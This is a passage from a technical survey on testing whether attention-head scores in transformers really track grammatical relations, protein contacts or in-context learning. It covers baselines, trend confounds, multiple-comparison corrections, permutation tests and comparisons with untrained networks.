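| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 | 11% |

The best head for noun compounds is more accurate than the best head for subjects, but it hardly improves on always choosing the next word. The same head, the tenth in layer 4, is also the best for passive auxiliaries, where it is right about twice as often as the next-word rule. It therefore does more than attend to the next word, which a test on noun compounds alone could not have shown.

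The standard labels sometimes need adjusting. One head links possessives through the "'s" in a phrase like "the dog's bone", while the standard labels use "dog". Clark and colleagues counted "'s" as correct, which is reasonable because either choice identifies the relation. But an auditor who accepts additional answers for a head should also accept them for the baseline.

Other simple rules sometimes beat purely positional ones. Clark and colleagues also tested coreference, which means finding an earlier mention of the same person or thing. Choosing the nearest other mention was right 27% of the time, while choosing the nearest mention with the same main word was right 52%. The best head reached 65%, which would have looked far more impressive if compared only with the positional rule. A simple rule-based system did slightly better than the head, at 69%.

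*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar pattern in a larger BERT with 384 heads. The best head was right for 86.4% of direct objects, compared with 40.5% for the best fixed offset, but for adjectives the gap was much smaller, at 84.0% and 78.7%. Htut, Phang and colleagues ignored the direction of each relation, so their accuracies are not directly comparable with Clark and colleagues'.

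They also tested whether further training changes these heads. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy on clauses that act as subjects ("*what she said* surprised me") rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. However, all seven accuracies they report for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the key contained only 27 examples. The number correct would then have risen from 13 to 17. With so few examples, and the best of 384 heads chosen each time, some head could easily do well by luck.

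**No single head parses a whole sentence.** Across all relations, the best head scored 34.5%, not far above the 26.3% from always choosing the next word. Htut and colleagues used a more generous test, in which an algorithm started from the sentence's correct root and turned each head's attention weights into the highest-scoring complete tree of relations. The best trees were still only slightly better than a chain linking each word to the next.

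Information about syntax is spread over many heads. When Clark and colleagues trained a small classifier on the attention weights of all 144 heads, it correctly identified the word that each word depends on grammatically 61% of the time. Adding word vectors, which represent each word's typical meaning and use, raised this to 77%. But a classifier given only word vectors and the distances between words reached 58%, so a trained combination of heads needs a stronger baseline than a single head does.

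### Contacts and binding sites in proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, of which there are 20 common kinds. The chain folds, so residues far apart in the sequence can end up next to each other. Two residues are in contact if they are within 8 ångströms (0.8 nanometres) in the folded structure. Researchers usually exclude pairs that are close together along the chain, because these are near each other however the chain folds.

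Protein language models treat residues as tokens, and many learn by predicting hidden residues from the rest of the sequence. They receive no structures during this training, so any agreement between a head's attention and a contact map comes from patterns in the sequences. These patterns arise because a change in one residue often requires a compensating change in a residue that touches it. Attending to a hidden residue's contacts can therefore help a model predict it.

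Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, examined five protein models, using 5,000 sequences for each property they tested. For a relation $f$, where $f(i,j)$ is 1 for a true pair and 0 otherwise, they computed the share of high attention

$$p(f) = \frac{\sum f(i,j)\,\mathbb{1}[a_{ij} > 0.3]}{\sum \mathbb{1}[a_{ij} > 0.3]}$$

where both sums run over all pairs in all sequences, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the best head of each model, between 44.5% and 63.2% of high-attention pairs were contacts, compared with 1.3% of all pairs. The difference remained significant after a correction for testing many heads.

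Vig and colleagues shuffled each row of attention weights among the tokens as a control, but did not compare these heads with a distance baseline. Shuffling destroys any preference for a particular distance, so a head that always attended ten residues back could score higher than its shuffled version if residues ten apart touch more often than average. A fixed distance is unlikely to produce contacts 45% of the time, but it could explain much smaller gains over 1.3%.

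The measure also doesn't count the contacts a head misses. A head needed only 100 high-attention pairs over the whole dataset to be included, so a head with 45 contacts among 100 such pairs would score the same as one with 45,000 among 100,000.

*Binding sites* are residues where a protein attaches to other molecules. They make up 4.8% of residues in the dataset, but one head in TapeBert, the smallest of the five models, directed about 49% of its high attention to them. Whether a residue is a binding site does not depend on where the head is attending from, so the main alternative explanation is that the head attends to a particular type of amino acid, rather than to residues at a particular distance. The same head put 83.2% of its attention on cysteine, an amino acid that makes up 1.3% of residues. It also put 64% of its high attention on residues that are chemically modified after the protein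 is made, which make up 0.8% of residues.

The head may therefore be detecting cysteine, and score well on the other two properties because cysteines often have them. An auditor could test this by comparing the head's attention to cysteines at binding sites with its attention to other cysteines. Vig and colleagues describe their analyses as purely associative and don't claim that the models rely on these heads.

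### Finding contact heads with ten labelled proteins

In June 2026 Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, turned the answer key into a way of selecting heads. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on ten proteins with known structures and extract each head's attention map. Contact is mutual but attention is directed, so combine the weights from $i$ to $j$ and from $j$ to $i$. Then apply the average product correction, explained below.
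2. Score each head by its precision on the top L/2 pairs, counting only pairs at least 24 residues apart.
3. Average the maps of the ten best heads. For a new protein, predict that the pairs with the highest averages are in contact.

**Average product correction.** Dunn, Wahl and Gloor (2008), in *Mutual information without the influence of phylogeny or entropy*, developed this correction for an older method, which lines up the sequences of related proteins and looks for positions that change together. Some positions score highly with almost every other position, which produces bright rows and columns in the map. If $\bar A_i$ is the average score of position $i$ with all others and $\bar A$ is the average over the whole map, the corrected score is

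$$A^{\text{corr}}_{ij} = A_{ij} - \frac{\bar A_i\,\bar A_j}{\bar A}$$

Suppose the map's average is 0.02. Two positions with averages of 0.06 and 0.04 have an expected background of 0.06 × 0.04/0.02 = 0.12, so subtracting the background reduces a raw score of 0.12 between them to zero. Two positions with averages of 0.01 and 0.02 have a background of 0.01, so a raw score of 0.08 becomes 0.07. The correction therefore moves the second pair above the first.

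In *Synthetic protein alignments by CCMgen quantify noise in residue-residue contact prediction*, Vorberg, Seemayer and Söding (2018) attribute much of this background to variability at each position. A position that varies a lot between related proteins forms many different amino acid combinations with any other position. The estimate for each combination has some random error, and the score sums the squares of these estimates, so the errors accumulate instead of cancelling. They show that the resulting bias is roughly proportional to the product of one factor for each position, which is also the form of the correction. Shared ancestry adds noise too, about half as much as variability does.

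Attention maps can have similar stripes for a different reason. When many residues attend to the same sink, its column is bright, and combining the two directions makes its row bright too. The correction lowers the score of every pair that includes the sink. In Thorstenson's experiments, however, it changed precision by at most about 0.4 percentage points, and on the main test the average of the ten best maps did slightly better without it (0.463 versus 0.459). Thorstenson suggests that the late layers of these models have already removed most of the background. An auditor should therefore check whether the correction helps a given head, since it may be needed only where the stripes are strong.

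The main test used ESM-2-650M, a protein model with 660 heads, and 29 proteins whose structures became public after the model's training data was collected. Thorstenson also removed proteins whose sequences closely resembled known ones.

| Method | Precision, top L/2 pairs |
|---|---|
| Average of all 660 heads | 0.163 |
| Average of heads in the last 30% of layers | 0.303 |
| Categorical Jacobian | 0.369 |
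| Best single head | 0.396 |
| Regression fitted to labels from 50 proteins | 0.457 |
| Average of the ten best heads | 0.459 |

The categorical Jacobian replaces each residue with each of the 19 other amino acids and records how the model's predictions change elsewhere in the protein. This takes about 3,800 model runs for a protein of 200 residues, while averaging attention maps takes one. Averaging found more contacts, but unlike the Jacobian, it uses labelled proteins to choose the heads.

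Choosing the right heads accounts for most of the gain. Fitting a weight for each head did no better than averaging the best ten, while averaging all the heads did far worse. Ten proteins are enough because the best heads stand out. Even when Thorstenson ranked the heads using only three proteins, the top ten heads were nearly the same as those chosen with 50.

The best head overall was the best for only 45% of individual proteins, so calling any one head *the* contact head would be misleading. This variation also helps explain why averaging heads works. But in the smallest ESM-2 model, where one head was usually best, averaging ten heads lowered precision from 0.249 to 0.211 on an older benchmark.

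On the same benchmark, the ten-head average in ESM-2-650M had a precision of 0.762, but it fell to 0.459 on the 29 newer proteins. The older proteins overlap with the model's training data, so their higher score may partly reflect memorised sequences. Thorstenson treats the 30-point drop as an upper limit on this effect, since the newer proteins may also be harder. Scoring a head against known structure can therefore overstate how well it generalises, even when the model never saw the structure labels.

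The method failed on two ProGen2 models, which predict each residue only from earlier ones. In the larger model, the best head scored 0.193 on the older benchmark, and the ten-head average was 0.112. Because both models come from the same family, the cause could be their one-directional attention or something else about how their developers trained them.

### Contact heads in a model trained on text

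In *RumiFold* (November 2026), Lu, Bau and Jin found contact heads in a model adapted from the chatbot Qwen3-8B. They froze the chatbot's weights and trained small additional matrices, called adapters, to predict protein structures. A separate protein model supplies a vector for each residue. When the adapted model predicts a structure, every residue can attend to every other, unlike tokens in ordinary text generation.

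They scored all 1,152 heads in a version trained only on protein folding, using 24 held-out proteins. The main measure was the AUC for predicting contacts from attention weights, among residue pairs at least six positions apart. After training, 39 heads had an AUC above 0.85. With the adapters switched off, no head exceeded 0.67 on the same inputs.

Any structural information already in the input vectors does not by itself explain the AUC of 0.85, because the original heads picked out contacts much less well from the same vectors. Existing positional preferences do not explain it either, because none of the original model's positional heads came close to that score. Training could have created new positional preferences, however, so a distance-only ranking would still be useful. An AUC of 0.85 also does not guarantee that the highest-weighted pairs are contacts.

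Lu and colleagues compared eight checkpoints (saved versions) of their models, five from the same line of training and three from separate runs. Each had between 29 and 75 contact heads, and ten heads were contact heads in all eight. Seven of these ten were duplicate-token heads in the original Qwen, which attend from a token to an earlier copy of it, compared with 0.4 expected by chance. Lu and colleagues suggest that training changed these heads from finding the same token to finding the residue in contact.

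One experiment tested whether folding depends on the contact heads by setting the outputs of some heads to zero and measuring lDDT. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how well the predicted distances between nearby residues match the true ones.

| Heads set to zero in the folding-only model | lDDT |
|---|---|
| None | 0.836 |
| Four with the highest contact scores | 0.677 |
| Four random heads, average of ten draws | 0.832 |

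Removing the four best contact heads lowered lDDT by 0.16, while none of the ten random draws lowered it by more than about 0.03. This is evidence that the model depends on these heads, in addition to the evidence about where they attend. But many heads matter to folding for reasons unrelated to contacts, and the ranking stopped predicting importance when Lu and colleagues removed more heads. Setting 32 or more of the *lowest*-scoring heads to zero did at least as much damage as setting the same number of the highest-scoring heads to zero.

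Some heads were contact heads in every checkpoint but mattered more in some checkpoints than in others. Removing the seven shared duplicate-token heads lowered lDDT by 0.18 in the models trained only to fold, but by 0.03 to 0.04 in RumiFold, the full model that also answers questions about proteins. Removing RumiFold's own four highest-scoring heads lowered its lDDT from 0.826 to 0.444. An auditor therefore can't assume that the heads that are important in one checkpoint are also important in another.

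Lu and colleagues also tested whether RumiFold uses contact heads when it answers questions about a structure it has already predicted. They left the folding step unchanged and removed heads only while the model processed the question. Removing the seven duplicate-token heads raised the average error in its reported distances from 2.6 to 6.6 ångströms. The model could still name the residue at a given position 96% of the time, so it had lost information about pairs of residues but not the ability to process the protein.

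The other three heads shared by all eight checkpoints were also contact heads, but removing them left the distance error unchanged at 2.6 ångströms. Removing three heads may do less damage than removing seven simply because fewer are lost. Still, these three met the same cut-off for agreement with the contact map in every checkpoint, and the model was just as accurate without them.

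## Checking head scores against known trends

For protein contacts, a measured structure gives the right answer for every pair of residues. Most behaviours have no such ground truth, but researchers may know when a behaviour appears in training, how it changes with model size, or which physical quantity it depends on. A head score that measures the behaviour should follow the same trend. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the score or with the hypothesis about the head. A match is weaker evidence than it may seem, because many other quantities also follow that trend.

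### How much a shared trend explains

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, studied how models separate the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They used Pythia, a family of open models with many published checkpoints. They measured performance by how well the distance between a model's vectors for the two uses of a word predicted people's ratings of how related those uses were. They then looked for heads whose attention from the ambiguous word to the preceding word changed in step with performance during training. Some heads explained up to 77% of the variance in performance. But in the smallest model, Pythia-14M, the logarithm of the training step alone explained about 85%.

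Partial correlation measures what remains after removing such a trend. If $x$ is a head's attention, $y$ is performance and $t$ is the logarithm of the training step, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot t} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xt}\,r_{yt}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xt}^2)(1-r_{yt}^2)}}$$

When $t$ explains 85% of the variance in $y$, the correlation $r_{yt}$ is 0.92. If a head's attention has a correlation of 0.90 with $t$, its correlation with performance will be about 0.83 even when the partial correlation is zero. If the head explains 77% of the variance in performance, its correlation is 0.88, but the partial correlation is only 0.28.

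This correction removes a smooth trend but not a sudden jump that two measures share. Performance in Pythia-14M rose abruptly around steps 1,000 to 2,000, so anything else that jumped at the same time would still correlate with performance.

Rivière and Trott therefore tested their candidate heads in other ways. Two heads in layer 3 of Pythia-14M had tracked performance closely. When the researchers changed "friendly lamb" to "friendly sort of lamb", one head still attended to "friendly", while the other attended mainly to "of". The second head had looked like a disambiguation head partly because the informative word always came immediately before the noun. Disabling the two heads lowered performance by about 0.03 more than disabling other heads in the layer, compared with the intact model's score of 0.15. In Pythia-410M, the extra drop averaged only 0.001 across layers, and there was none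 in the best layer.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

The best-known trend links induction heads to in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token minus the loss on the 500th. This difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Induction scores rose in the same window, in models of many sizes. Neither rose in single-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads.

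Olsson and colleagues list several reasons for caution. Their larger models had only about 15 checkpoints, so a coincidence in timing is less surprising. Models might also learn at this point to combine the work of different layers, which could produce induction heads and other mechanisms for in-context learning at the same time.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture so that each head could mix the previous token's key into the current one, which lets even a single layer perform induction. In-context learning then appeared in one-layer models and arrived earlier in deeper ones. This shift is much stronger evidence than the original match in timing, though the change could also help other mechanisms that need information about the previous token. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. They had no such removal tests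 for their largest models.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026), Xu found that attention sinks can form at the same time as induction heads. In Pythia 1B, the checkpoint at about 6 billion tokens was the first with at least three strong induction heads and also the first at which a tenth of all heads were sinks. Someone studying only these checkpoints could link in-context learning to sinks as easily as to induction heads. In OLMo 1B, however, induction heads had formed by 23 billion tokens, well before the proportion of sink heads jumped from 7% to 70% between 117 and 264 billion.

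Sinks can also contaminate a search for heads that changed when a capability appeared. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) inserted attention patterns from a later checkpoint into an earlier one, one head at a time, and ranked the heads by the effect on the correct answer. Many of the top heads were sinks, so the paper discarded any head whose weight on the first token had increased for every query.

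A stable trend for the whole model can hide large changes in individual heads. Xu compared the induction heads present when the first ones formed with those present at the end of training, and found an intersection over union of only 0.29 to 0.33 across three models. In the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE, the two strongest early heads gave the induction target more than 150 times the attention expected from a uniform spread, but by the end of training they gave it no more than three times the uniform level. An auditor who picks heads at the final checkpoint and traces them backwards will miss heads like these.

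The cut-off for counting heads also has to be comparable throughout training. Xu measured induction selectivity in Pythia 1B with randomly chosen targets in place of the true ones. At five checkpoints, the 99th percentile of these null scores stayed between 1.45 and 2.08, but the maximum varied from 7 to 767. A cut-off set at the maximum could therefore by itself create a trend in the number of induction heads counted.

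### Function-vector heads

In-context learning can also mean few-shot learning, where the model performs a task on a new input by following worked examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) asked whether few-shot learning depends on induction heads or on function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task.

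Shuffling the answers in a prompt's examples stops them from demonstrating the task. A head's function-vector score is the increase in the model's output for the correct answer when the head's output on the shuffled prompt is replaced with its average output on intact prompts for the same task. A high score means that this average output can restore information that the shuffled examples lack.

The study covered 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to test them. Each test prompt had ten examples. The study disabled between 1% and 20% of heads at a time by replacing their outputs with averages over the task data.

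The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score hardly overlapped. In seven models the two sets shared no heads, and in the others they shared 5% to 15%. Yet the scores were correlated, and a typical function-vector head was at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing top induction heads could therefore hurt performance because some also acted as function-vector heads. To separate the effects, Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

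| | Induction heads | Function-vector heads |
|---|---|---|
| First appear in Pythia models, out of 143,000 steps | About step 1,000 | About step 16,000 |
| Average score afterwards | Level or slightly falling | Gradually rising |
| Effect of removal on few-shot accuracy, above 1 billion parameters | Similar to removing random heads | Large drop |
| Effect of removal on the loss difference between tokens 50 and 500, above 345 million parameters | Larger | Smaller |

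Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. Choosing heads by timing alone would therefore have favored induction heads, which mattered less in the finished models. The last row also helps explain why these results conflict with those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured the loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures an effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only attention on random tokens. Testing on separate tasks does not remove this advantage. The removal tests also used fully trained models, so induction heads may still have caused the first improvement during training. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector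 scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

The scores did not, however, follow the trend with model size. As models got larger, the effect of removing function-vector heads grew relative to that of removing induction heads, but function-vector scores had no clear relationship with size. They were highest in Pythia 1B and 1.4B, perhaps because these models have unusually large head dimensions. The highest induction score in a model rose slightly with size, while the average of the top 2% fell, so even the direction of a trend can depend on how an auditor summarises the heads. Larger models usually have more heads, which gives their highest score more chances to be extreme.

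### Comparing heads at the same checkpoint

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well models' word predictions explain human reading times. This fit improves early in training and then often declines. In three of four reading datasets, the peak coincided with the emergence of induction heads and of heads that track grammar, even though the timing of the peak varied widely between models. Comparing many heads at a single checkpoint is one way to remove the effect of time.

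If these heads cause the decline, removing the highest-scoring ones should improve the fit most. Aoyama and Wilcox removed heads one at a time from five models and calculated 200 correlations between head scores and the effects of removal. In Pythia-70M after 2 billion training tokens, the correlation for induction scores was 0.70 on one dataset, as predicted. But the correlations for induction scores were generally positive in Pythia and negative in small GPT-2 models. They report that none remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. By the usual test, a correlation of 0.70 across 48 heads should easily remain significant after that correction, so the difference in sign between Pythia and GPT-2 is a better reason to doubt that these heads cause the decline.

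Comparing separately trained copies of a model also removes the effect of time. Aoyama and Wilcox cite earlier work by Chen and colleagues, who found that grammatical attention patterns emerged in BERT shortly before its performance on a grammar test suddenly improved. But the strength of these patterns did not correlate significantly with the test results across 25 copies with different random starting points.

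### Attention-head binding

Tran's *Attention-Head Binding as a Term-Conditioned Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* tested a score against the learning of technical terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text", which mean more than their separate words. The score, EB* (effective binding), uses attention to measure how strongly heads bind a term's tokens into a unit. The study covered 41 accessibility terms and 205 prompts in seven models: three sizes of Pythia, OLMo-1B, a small GPT-2 trained from five random starting points, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

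As a control, Tran included nonsense terms, which had an average binding of 0.26, compared with 0.74 for real terms. The metric is therefore unlikely to detect only attention to the previous token, since nonsense terms also have previous tokens. But real terms are more familiar as well as more meaningful. If "screen" and "reader" often occur together in the training data and the nonsense pairs do not, the gap could reflect familiarity with the pair rather than a concept of a screen reader. Familiar pairs of words that don't form a term would be a harder test.

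The rank correlation between binding and behaviour fell from +0.57 early in training to −0.20 later. Tran interprets this as behaviour depending on binding at first and later decoupling from it. The early correlation could also arise because both improve with training. Later, binding may have little room left to change. In an earlier version of the study, *Attention-Head Binding as a Mechanistic Marker of Accessibility Concept Emergence* (2026), Tran reported that binding in Pythia 1B levelled off at step 15,000, while behaviour kept improving until step 143,000. The later correlation is also weak, accounting for only 4% of the variance in ranks.

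Binding rose before behaviour in 90% of comparisons in OLMo-1B and 73% in the small GPT-2. One would expect this order if binding helps a model learn a term, but it would also occur if binding were easier to detect, since a continuous score can start rising before the model gives its first correct answer.

Removing the binding heads lowered accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in Pythia 160M but raised it by 33.3 points in Pythia 2.8B. Tran concludes that the smaller model needs these heads, while the larger one has replaced them with something better. However, the earlier version reported the same two figures, and its pilot set had only 12 prompts covering three terms. Two of 12 prompts is 16.7% and four is 33.3%, so the opposite results may depend on a few answers.

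The other models do not show a clear trend with size. Removing binding heads had almost no effect in OLMo and Qwen, which recognised nearly all the terms anyway. In SmolLM3, removal gave a slightly negative specificity (−0.043), which Tran attributes to knowledge spread over many heads. Four of the five small GPT-2 models seemed to depend on the heads, but in the fifth the heads seemed to suppress correct answers. Because these models differed despite having the same size and design, comparing one 160M model with one 2.8B model cannot establish an effect of size.

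Tran also used the score to predict that models with high binding but middling accuracy would improve when given examples, because they should already know the terms. Accuracy rose by up to 61 percentage points in one such case, and by 18 to 37 points in replications across most of the models. But examples often help models that have no special binding, so the informative comparison is with checkpoints that have similar accuracy and low binding.

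### Attention and the physics of a thin film

Physical experiments provide trends that do not depend on training time. In *Attention-Based Explainability for Structure-Property Relationships*, Slautin, Pratiush and colleagues (2025) studied a film of lead titanate, a ferroelectric material. The film contains domains, which are regions with different directions of electric polarisation. A voltage can switch these directions. The team trained a transformer with one attention layer to predict the material's response at a point from a small image of the surrounding domains.

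The first test of the method used artificial data with a known right answer. Each input was a noisy curve with three peaks, and the model had to predict the height of the first. Each point's importance was the average attention weight it received from all points on the curve. These scores were compared with those from SHAP, a standard method that estimates how much each part of the input contributes to a prediction in combination with the others.

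| Test on 500 artificial curves | Averaged attention | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the position of the first peak | 0.97 | 0.45 |
| Typical error in position | 3% | 13% |
| Follows the height of the first peak | No | Yes |

Attention located the peak more precisely, but the size of the attention weights gave no information about the peak's height, which the model was predicting. This is partly because softmax fixes the total weight, so a taller peak cannot raise that total.

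Slautin and colleagues compared attention with known physics on the real film. The stiffness of the material affects the resonance frequency of the measuring probe. Stiffness changes sharply at walls between a-domains, polarised in the plane of the film, and c-domains, polarised perpendicular to it. It hardly changes at walls between two c-domains with opposite polarisation. When the model predicted the resonance frequency, the centre of the image received relatively more attention at a-c walls and less at c-c walls. When it predicted the voltage offset of the switching cycle, attention varied with the polarisation of the c-domains, which is consistent with the built-in electric fields thought to cause the offset.

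The contrast between the two kinds of wall is more convincing evidence than a general tendency to attend to walls would be. But the two kinds also look different in the images, and Slautin and colleagues offered the physical explanations after seeing the maps, without having predicted which walls would stand out.

These importance values are averages for the whole attention layer, so the study supports using averaged attention to locate relevant parts of an image in a small model, but it does not validate a per-head score. The result also doesn't carry over easily to deep language models. With only one attention layer, each position still represents mainly its own pixel when the model attends to it, whereas in later layers of a deep model, a position may also hold information from many other tokens. An auditor could adapt the experiment by calculating a map for each head and testing it against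 the same physical predictions.

### A procedure for testing trends

1. *State the expected trend beforehand.* Write down where the score should rise or fall, which measure of behaviour it should follow, and how you will summarise the heads. For in-context learning, this means choosing between few-shot accuracy and the loss difference before looking at either curve.
2. *Include a case where the trend should fail.* For induction, this could be a one-layer model, where the score should stay low. For technical terms, it could be a familiar pair of words that has no special meaning.
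3. *Remove the shared trend before correlating.* Use partial correlation to adjust for the logarithm of training step or model size, or correlate the changes between successive checkpoints. If both quantities jump at the same time, compare different heads at one checkpoint, or separately trained copies of the model at the same step.

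## Ruling out artefacts: chance agreement, untrained networks and shortcuts

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. If none of them tracks a given feature and an auditor tests each one at the 5% level, about 51 will pass by chance. Picking the best head makes the problem worse. If the scores are independent normal noise, the highest of the 1,024 will average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. A score that high would have a p-value of about 0.0007 for a head chosen in advance.

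### Correcting for the number of heads

The simplest protection is to select and test on different data. The auditor scores every head on half of the texts, picks the best one, and tests only that head on the other half. Because this is a single test, the usual 5% level applies. Das, for example, chose heads for tracking speakers on one set of 50 recordings and ran the main steering tests on others. The two halves must not share anything that could make a chance result in one recur in the other, such as sentences from the same document.

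If there is too little data to split, the auditor can correct for the number of tests instead. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by that number. For 1,024 heads the level becomes 0.05/1,024, or 0.000049, so a head must score about 3.9 standard deviations above the mean to pass. The probability of even one false pass is then at most 5%. *Holm's method* gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/1,024, the next with 0.05/1,023 and so on, stopping at the first failure.

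A *false-discovery correction* tolerates some false passes but limits their expected share. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{0.05\,k}{m}$$

The first $k$ heads pass. For 60 of 1,024 heads to pass, the 60th smallest p-value must be at most 0.0029, and about three of the 60 may be false positives. That error rate is acceptable for a shortlist of heads to ablate, but a claim about one specific head needs the stricter correction.

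The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when heads resemble each other, because 1,024 similar heads amount to fewer than 1,024 separate tests. In Llama-3.1-8B, each group of four heads shares its keys and values. *Transformer Connectomics* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the lengths of two heads' outputs correlate across tokens. The average strength was 0.36 for heads in the same group and 0.18 for heads in different groups of the same layer.

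A permutation test on the maximum takes such correlations into account:

1. Score all the heads against the true labels and record the highest score, $T_{\text{obs}}$.
2. Shuffle the labels, score all the heads again with the same shuffled labels, and record the highest score.
3. Repeat the second step $B$ times and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles produce a maximum score at least as high as the real one, the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the attention weights, so similar heads stay similar. If some heads have much noisier scores than others, the auditor should standardise the scores first, or the noisiest heads will set the maximum. The shuffle should also preserve any simpler pattern that could explain the score. For grammatical relations, the auditor should therefore shuffle labels only among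 word pairs the same distance apart.

Auditors have rarely searched over only the number of heads. Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, compared two rankings of 192 heads in Google's Gemma 4 31B. One ranked heads by how strongly they attend to matching words in English sentences, and the other by how much their removal hurt performance on tasks such as copying strings of bits. Four heads that mattered most for these tasks were all among the top 38 for matching words, which would happen by chance with probability 0.0013. Bektursun had fixed the cut-off in advance, but also calculated that the p-value would rise to 0.013 if someone had picked the best of three attention scores and three cut-offs.

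Even 0.013 is too low. The calculation behind it leaves out one of the five heads that came first or second on the tasks, which ranked only 114th for matching words. Including that head raises the simple probability from 0.0013 to 0.006. Three of the other four heads are also in the same layer, so shuffling scores across all six layers may treat a property of that layer as a coincidence between heads.

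*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) avoids this problem by repeating the entire selection procedure on shuffled labels, with the same shortlist sizes and thresholds. It also does not calculate a p-value when there are fewer than eight distinct pairs of examples for either selection or evaluation.

### Comparing a set of heads with random sets

A ranking of heads can be highly repeatable without identifying anything special. Held-out data protects against luck, but a head that always attends to the previous token will do so on held-out data too. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested repeatability in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images. They used 12 versions of an attention score to find the 100 heads that attend most to the part of an image that a question is about. The sets from two random halves of the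 data had 96 to 99 heads in common.

They then forced the heads in each set to attend to one of four pictures in a grid. Their steering score was the probability of the correct answer when the heads attended to the right picture, minus its probability when the heads attended to a wrong one. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than random sets with the same number of heads in each layer (the smallest p-value was 0.14). Individual random sets scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so comparing the chosen heads with a single random set could have made them look much better or much worse than they were.

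The number of random sets also limits how small a p-value can be. In a second test, Kadir and Sonntag stopped each set from attending to the image at all. After Holm's correction, only two of the 12 sets had a significant effect, and these were the two compared with 250 random sets. With 12 tests, the correction requires the smallest p-value to be at most 0.05/12, which requires at least 239 random sets. The other ten had only 20 each, which cannot give a p-value below 1/21, or 0.048, so even the several that beat all 20 could not have passed. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which applies Holm's correction to eight ablation tests, uses 500 random baselines for each.

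### Untrained networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the number of locations tested. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that AI interpretability has a similar problem. It cites studies in which many popular methods, including some that rely on interventions, gave plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights.

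Its own example is a BERT model with random weights that reads 300 sentences from film reviews. Some directions in the model's activations correlated significantly, at the 5% level, with whether a review was positive. A correction for multiple tests would remove these correlations. It is harder to dismiss the finding that a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations, predicted the sentiment better than guessing. A random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which words appear in positive reviews. This information is already in the text, and the network did not compute it.

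The proposed remedy is to run the same analysis on networks with the same design and random weights. The p-value formula is the one above, with random networks in place of shuffled labels. The paper applied it to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each:

- *Sentiment.* Every layer of trained BERT beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks.
- *Parts of speech.* Only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks.
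- *Locations of places.* The word embeddings of Pythia-160M already explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. After random layers, the figure was 38%. The trained model's final layers did significantly better than the random ones.

A trained network that fails this test may still represent the feature. The failure only means that the score doesn't distinguish what the network learned from what was already in the input.

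These experiments tested probes on whole layers, but head scores can have the same problem. Li and colleagues grouped the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small by whether their outputs grew and shrank on the same tokens. They compared the groups with the seven roles that earlier researchers assigned to 26 of these heads. *Purity* is the share of the 26 heads that fall in the most common group for their role. *Normalised mutual information* measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much a head's group reveals about its role.

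| | Purity | Normalised mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Trained GPT-2 Small | 0.81–0.85 | 0.37–0.41 |
| Same design, random weights | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Trained, with roles shuffled among the 26 heads | about 0.66 | about 0.17 |

Li and colleagues report a purity of 0.81 for the trained network, but an untrained network reaches 0.70. Purity is also easy to inflate, since putting every head in one group gives a purity of 1. Mutual information separates the trained network from the untrained one much more clearly, although it is still 0.17 when the roles are shuffled. Li and colleagues used only one untrained network, so they cannot estimate how much such networks vary. Their p-values come from the shuffled roles.

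Some attention patterns appear without training. In a newly initialised model that predicts the next token, the attention logits are usually close to zero, so the query at position $i$ gives each of the $i$ visible tokens a weight of about $1/i$. In a text of 1,000 tokens, the first token receives a total of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000, or about 7.5, while the average token receives 1. A score that adds up the attention each token receives will therefore favour anything that tends to come early in a text, such as a title or a person's full name.

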